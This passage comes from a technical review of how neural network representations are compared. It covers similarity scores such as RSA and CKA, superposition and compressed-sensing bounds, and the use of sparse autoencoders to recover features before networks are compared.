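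$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within or between families.

| Score | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| Two versions of canonical correlation analysis | 1.55 and 1.02 |

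Among the methods that fit one network to another, separation fell as the fit became more flexible. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports the same order with another measure of clustering: 0.56 for RSA, 0.29 for soft matching, 0.21 for Procrustes and 0.13 for regression. Scores followed a similar pattern when the methods were used on brain data to separate regions of the visual cortex across four people.

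Flexibility does not explain all the scores in the table, since CKA and Procrustes ignore the same rotations but their scores differ by almost a full point. The features with the most variance dominate CKA, and the families may differ mainly in those features. Wu, Saha and colleagues describe RSA as unaffected by rotation, but they used correlation distance, which depends somewhat on the axes and so gives RSA an advantage.

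A high $d'$ means that a score separates models well by architecture and training, which doesn't necessarily make it better at detecting whether two models compute the same thing. Regression may separate the families poorly because models in every family contain much the same linearly decodable information, a possibility the researchers leave open.

They also combined all the scores with a method that strengthens a similarity when several scores agree on it, and reached a $d'$ of 12.42. The method repeatedly pulls each model closer to its nearest neighbours, so part of this increase probably comes from sharpening groups that were already present in the separate scores. In the combined result, self-supervised models, which learn without category labels, formed one group regardless of architecture. Self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to ResNets trained with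 labels.

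## When a layer encodes more features than it has units

Dravid and colleagues' explanation for recurring units assumes that a network has more features to encode than units. If so, most features can't have their own unit, and two networks that encode exactly the same features may still differ in both tuning and geometry.

### Three features in two units

Suppose a stimulus has $n$ feature values, listed in a vector $z$, and a layer with $m$ units encodes them linearly:

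$$y=Az,\qquad m<n.$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* uses the term superposition for a layer encoding more features than it has units. Each column of $A$ is the direction in which the layer encodes one feature, and each row contains one unit's weights for all the features. Every encoded feature needs a nonzero weight in some unit, and there are fewer units than features, so at least one unit must have mixed selectivity.

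Here are two invented networks that each encode three features with two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | $z_1-z_2$ | $z_3$ |
| Network 2 | $z_1-z_3$ | $z_2$ |

If the features are never negative and usually zero, little information is lost. In network 1, a positive response from unit 1 gives the value of $z_1$, and a negative response gives the value of $z_2$. This fails only when both features are active and partly cancel. If each is active in 1% of stimuli, independently of the other, both are active in 1 in 10,000 stimuli.

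Trained networks can find such arrangements. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it, with negative outputs set to zero. With five features and two units, a network trained on features that were usually active stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. As features became active less often, networks began to store more of them than they had units, at first in opposite pairs like $z_1$ and $z_2$ above. Networks that didn't set negative outputs to zero never stored more features than they had units.

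Mixed units alone are not evidence of superposition. The layer described earlier, with units $(3a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(3a-b)/\sqrt2$, has two mixed units but only two features. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways units can be mixed without superposition: the features can be perpendicular but not line up with the units, as in this layer; the features can be encoded nonlinearly; or the code can be compositional and have no separate features.

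### How many units sparse features need

In network 1, adding the same amount to $z_1$ and $z_2$ leaves the activity unchanged, so infinitely many feature values fit any pattern. Compressed sensing is the mathematical theory of how to choose the right one when most of the values are zero. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once, about

$$k\ln\frac nk$$

units are enough, up to a constant factor. The matrix $A$ must also roughly preserve the distances between sparse feature vectors, so that no two of them produce the same activity. Random matrices usually do. One recovery method considers every $z$ that would produce the observed activity and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For 1,000 features with ten active at a time, the formula gives 46 units.

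*Toy Models of Superposition* points out that the number of features a layer can hold grows only in proportion to its number of units if the share of active features stays fixed. With 1% of features active, the formula allows about 22 features per unit.

That recovery method is nonlinear, and a linear probe needs more units. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between encoding features linearly and being able to read them linearly. They prove that reading every feature with a linear probe, to within a fixed error for every combination of $k$ active features, takes at least on the order of

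$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac nk$$

units, and that about $k^2\ln n$ are enough. The square arises because the probe for one feature also responds slightly to all the others. In the worst case, $k$ of these errors have the same sign and add up, so each must be smaller than the permitted error divided by $k$. Making random directions overlap $k$ times less takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies both formulas to a million features with 100 active at once. Ignoring the constants, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 units and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical language-model layer has around 4,096 units, so a feature could be recoverable in principle even if no linear probe reads it reliably.

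A probe needs far fewer units if occasional mistakes are acceptable. With 4,096 units and random directions, 100 active features of strength 1 shift a probe's output by about 0.16, while the feature it is meant to detect shifts it by 1. A threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong answer in only about 0.07% of cases. But each feature is present in only 0.01% of stimuli, so, as with the monarch butterfly unit, false alarms would still outnumber hits, here by about seven to one. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a feature this rare is easy to decode (the third meaning of "prioritises").

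### Similarity scores and the Gram matrix

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what RSA and linear CKA measure in such layers. The inner product between the patterns for stimuli $s$ and $t$ is

$$y_s^{\top}y_t=z_s^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_t=z_s^{\top}G\,z_t,\qquad G=A^{\top}A.$$

The Gram matrix $G$ has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries give the squared length of each feature's direction, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features' directions overlap.

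Liu and colleagues then compare two networks, $a$ and $b$, that encode the same features with different matrices. They assume that the features have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so $z_tz_t^{\top}$ averages to the identity matrix over many stimuli. The average product of the two networks' inner products is then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(z_s^{\top}G_az_t)(z_t^{\top}G_bz_s)\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[z_s^{\top}G_aG_bz_s\bigr]=\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b).$$

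The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two Gram matrices. The same steps give variances of $\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)$, so the correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

Linear CKA approaches the same value. If all the features are at right angles to each other, both Gram matrices are diagonal and the value reduces to the earlier formula for two layers with variance shares $v_k$ and $w_k$. With superposition, the value also depends on which features overlap.

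For the two small networks, the Gram matrices are

$$G_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&1&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The products of the two matrices' corresponding entries add up to 3, and each matrix's squared entries add up to 5, so the score is 0.6. The networks encode the same three features with the same strength, and differ only in which two share a unit. Linear regression doesn't give a perfect score either. The best linear prediction of $z_2$ from network 1 explains half of the variance in $z_2$, because unit 1 mixes $z_2$ with $z_1$. If the networks differed only by a rotation, regression, RSA and CKA would all give a score of 1.

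### Expected scores for random projections

Liu and colleagues also calculated the score for two networks whose matrices contain independent random numbers. For Gaussian numbers, the expected score is approximately

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

With 100 units and 1,000 features, this is only 0.09, even though both networks encode every feature.

The score can be this low even though $A$ roughly preserves distances. Suppose ten features of strength 1 are active for each stimulus. About 90% of stimulus pairs then have no active features in common, and nearly all the rest have one, so the true inner products are mostly 0 or 1. With 100 units, the directions of two unrelated features overlap by about 0.1. The inner product of two stimuli's patterns includes about 100 such overlaps, one for each pairing of their active features, and their signs are random, so the total error is about 1. This error is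 small compared with each pattern's squared length of about 10, so distances are roughly preserved, but it is as large as the effect of one shared feature. The errors differ between the networks and outweigh the agreement that comes from shared features, which makes the score low.

The Gaussian formula overstates the effect of superposition, because random directions overlap even when there are enough units to make them orthogonal. The table compares it with the expected score for random matrices with orthogonal rows of equal length, which is $m/n$. Both columns assume 1,000 features.

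| Units | Score, Gaussian matrices | Score, perpendicular rows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 units there is no superposition, but Gaussian matrices still give a score of only 0.50. With 100 units, the two scores are almost the same, so nearly all of the shortfall there comes from having too few units.

### When networks that share less score higher

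Liu and colleagues next simulated pairs of networks in which each network encoded 1,000 features and shared between 70% and 100% of them with the other. They kept one network's size fixed and varied the other's.

For Gaussian matrices, the expected score is the fraction of features the two networks share, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many units each network has. Suppose 50 features are active at a time, so compressed sensing requires about 150 units. A 450-unit network and a 150-unit network that encode the same features score about 0.20, while two 450-unit networks that share only 700 features score about 0.22. The pair that shares fewer features therefore scores higher. Liu and colleagues also found such reversals in their simulations.

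The reversal occurs only when the two networks being compared differ in compression. At a fixed number of units and features, the score rises with the share of common features. Comparing networks of equal width is therefore safer than comparing a small network with a large one, but networks of equal width can still differ in compression because they may encode different numbers of features.

Liu and colleagues note that their theory fits an earlier finding that smaller models have less similar activity. If larger models pack their features less tightly, their similarity scores could rise even if they share no more features.

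### What the result assumes

The derivation requires the layer to encode the features linearly. If a unit responds to the XOR of two inputs, the analyst has to list that XOR as a separate feature. The claim that two networks have "the same features" therefore depends on a list that nobody has for a real network.

The assumption of equal variance strongly affects the score. The formula still holds for unequal variances if each column of $A$ is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, but a feature with a large variance, like the easy feature in the parity networks, then dominates both Gram matrices. In the example with 100 units and 1,000 features, if one shared feature accounts for half the variance in each network, the expected score rises from 0.09 to about 0.95, although the other 999 features overlap as randomly as before. Correlated features can have a similar effect, because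 they concentrate variance in a few directions that both networks encode. Low scores are therefore a risk mainly when the variance is spread over many features.

The networks' matrices must also be independent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that features may overlap in similar ways in networks with similar architectures and training, which would raise the score. Some units recur across separately trained networks, which suggests that real networks' matrices are not fully independent.

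Finally, the theorem concerns inner products, but RSA often uses distances, and a squared Euclidean distance also depends on the lengths of the two patterns. Suppose each of the 1,000 features is active in 1% of stimuli, independently of the others. Stimuli with more active features then lie further from everything else in both networks, which raises the RSA score from 0.09 to about 0.70. If every stimulus has exactly ten active features of equal strength, the score is only about 0.05. An analyst applying the theorem to an RDM therefore needs to know how the number of active features varies across stimuli.

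A low score still reflects a real difference between networks. Two networks with different Gram matrices confuse different features when there is noise, and new linear readouts trained on them generalise differently, as Bordelon and Pehlevan's analysis of the kernel implies. Liu and colleagues accept that the scores correctly measure how similar the activity is, but they object to treating this as the similarity of the features.

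### Recovering the features before comparing

If the features are still recoverable, an analyst could compare them instead of the raw activity. The usual tool for recovering them is a sparse autoencoder. A common type, TopK, computes a weighted sum of the layer's units for each component, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then reconstructs the activity by multiplying each active component's direction by its value and adding the results.

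Liu and colleagues first tested whether training could produce compressed features that a practical decoder can recover. They simulated 1,024 features with 32 or 64 active at once, for which the formula gives about 111 and 177 units. They trained an encoder and decoder together to compress and restore the features, and treated the compressed activity as a network's activity. They trained pairs of these systems from different random starting weights, using 50 seeds in all. The regression score between the two systems' raw activity fell as the number of units shrank. When they used the features recovered from one system to predict the other's activity, the score stayed close to 1 until there were too few units for recovery. This confirms that the low raw scores did not come from lost information. A high score was almost guaranteed once recovery worked, because each system's activity is a weighted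 sum of the true features.

Sparse autoencoders given the activity but not the true features restored part of the lost alignment. This setup is closer to what an analyst faces, but the autoencoders were still given the correct numbers of total and active features.

For real networks, Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from two image models, DINO and CLIP. They scored each pair in both directions, giving 1,260 scores, and used 40,000 ImageNet photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Each autoencoder had twice as many components as its layer had units, with 64 active at a time. The components generally predicted the other layer's activity better than the raw units did. Liu and colleagues extend this finding to language models in their abstract, but the experiments they describe all use images.

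The image result is weaker evidence for superposition than it may seem. The two autoencoders in each pair were trained together, partly to reconstruct each layer from the other layer's components, which is the same task that the score measures. They could also use a nonlinear step that ordinary regression lacks. Separately trained autoencoders would be a fairer test.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal* (2024) matched autoencoder components from different language models by the correlation of their activity and found significant similarities between the resulting spaces. *Back to the Feature* used sparse autoencoders to compare language models with electrode recordings from people listening to a story. Different regions of the cortex looked much alike when compared using the models' original units, but the autoencoder components revealed different sets of features for different regions.

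### Matching units before and after decomposition

Superposition should lower scores that pair individual units even more than it lowers RSA scores. In the two small networks, the best one-to-one matching of units has an average correlation of 0.25, while the RSA score is 0.6. Matching the recovered features would give 1. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives a general example. A unit that responds to one feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt r$ with a unit that mixes $r$ features equally, including that one, which is 0.58 for three features.

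A test of this idea used pairs of small networks trained to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units. Each feature was active in 10% of stimuli. The two networks in a pair differed only in their starting weights, but they combined their shared features quite differently. Almost every unit's weights for these features had a correlation below 0.5 with those of its best match in the other network.

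Replacing the units with 64 sparse components greatly raised the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for those with 8. Longon and colleagues suspect that the smallest networks had too few features in common. Compressed sensing suggests that 8 units would also be too few to recover all the features, even if both networks had encoded them, because the formula gives about 15 units for an average of 6.4 active features. With 32 units, the score approached 1 but didn't reach it, perhaps because the autoencoders' reconstructions were imperfect.

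Longon and colleagues repeated the test on image classifiers, using two copies each of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT):

| Network and layer | Soft matching with components instead of units |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, intermediate | lower |
| ResNet-50, deep | higher |
| ViT, intermediate | higher |
| ViT, deep | higher, with a larger gain |

They suggest that deep layers encode more complex and rarer features, which are easier to store in superposition. The transformer result has another possible explanation, because the units came from the outputs of the transformer's blocks, whose axes may be largely arbitrary. An autoencoder that found sparse directions could improve the matching there even if the layer had no more features than units.

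Regression is a better test of superposition because it ignores rotations. In both the small networks and the classifiers, components from one network generally predicted the other's units better than the original units did. The components also better predicted fMRI responses in a person viewing photographs, raising the score by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer. Three other people showed similar patterns. Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with random weights to control for the larger number of predictors.

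However, predicting one network's components from the other's usually gave lower scores than predicting units from units. Scores improved only for the small networks with 32 units. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to errors in both autoencoders and to redundant components. They also acknowledge that, in real networks, the autoencoder might construct new features rather than recover existing ones.

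### Are sparse components better units?

If the superposition model is correct, each sparse component should ideally correspond to one feature, while most units mix several. Counting components would then measure the first meaning of "prioritises" better than counting units would. But the components depend on how the autoencoder was trained.

An autoencoder learns by reducing its squared reconstruction error. Leaving out a feature with 1% of the variance adds at most 1% of the total variance to the error, so an autoencoder with too few components leaves out such features first. A difficult feature like parity may therefore be missing from the components even if the network's outputs depend on it. Sparse components can separate features that share a unit, but they don't remove the bias towards high-variance features.

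In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more favourable theory, which assumes that activity consists of sparse combinations of a fixed set of "atomic" features. If these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller set that reproduces the activity exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. They also prove that an autoencoder with too few components recovers the most common features first, if it uses a suitable number of active components. A feature is guaranteed a component if it occurs often enough compared with all the features that don't fit. Larger autoencoders should then keep these components and add others for rarer features.

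One study tested whether the components an autoencoder learns persist in larger autoencoders. It used two models that turn text into vectors of 3,072 and 4,096 numbers, and trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 components on 90 million texts. Two components counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 components, 72.6% of components for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger autoencoder. More common components were more likely to persist.

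Peng and colleagues also trained autoencoders of size 16,384 on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the autoencoders' components matched across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components. The sparse components were much more stable, but an analyst who changed the training texts would still get a considerably different list of components.

The number of components also affects what each one responds to. In an autoencoder with 4,096 components, one component responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest autoencoder had separate components for several of these meanings. Small autoencoders can therefore have mixed components for much the same reason that layers have mixed units.

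Components can also become too narrow. A small autoencoder had one component for texts beginning with "a". Medium-sized ones split it into components for "ab", "ap" and other pairs of letters, and the largest had both the general component and the specific ones. The split disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use more components at once. The number of components for a feature therefore depends on the network and on two settings the analyst chooses, the autoencoder's size and how many components it can use at once.

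Stable components need not be correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulated data with known features and found that sparse autoencoders learned substantially wrong directions. The autoencoders recovered features less well when familiar features appeared in new combinations, such as the first with the third after training on the first with the second and the second with the third.

To find the cause, they kept the learned directions but replaced the encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination for each stimulus separately. This didn't close the gap. Given the true directions, the same algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly at every size they tested, so the information was still in the activity and the main difficulty was learning the directions. A classical method for learning the directions did better on small problems but also failed when there were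 many features.

Their results on language models are more encouraging. With learned directions, the separate search for each stimulus gave better features for probes than a TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets tested with Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-70M, it was the only method without labels to beat a probe on the raw activity. Some weaknesses of sparse autoencoders may therefore come from how researchers train them, rather than from the idea that activity is a sparse combination of features.

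The two sets of findings are compatible because Peng and colleagues mostly measured whether autoencoders agree with each other, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured whether they find the true features. Peng and colleagues did check some known features, such as the first letters of a text, cities and biological species, and the two largest autoencoder sizes identified these best on average. But such checks cover only features that the researchers thought to label.

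Peng and colleagues note earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same activity learn different components even when only the random seed differs. This also complicates comparisons between networks, because a low match between two networks' components could come from the autoencoders alone. Training two autoencoders on one layer of a single network and matching their components would give a useful baseline, since a comparison of different networks is unlikely to score higher.

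None of these tests shows that a network's output depends on the components. The original units can work just as well for finding what the output depends on, as hidden units did in Arora and colleagues' verb-agreement experiment. Components have a clearer advantage in layers without preferred axes, such as the residual stream.
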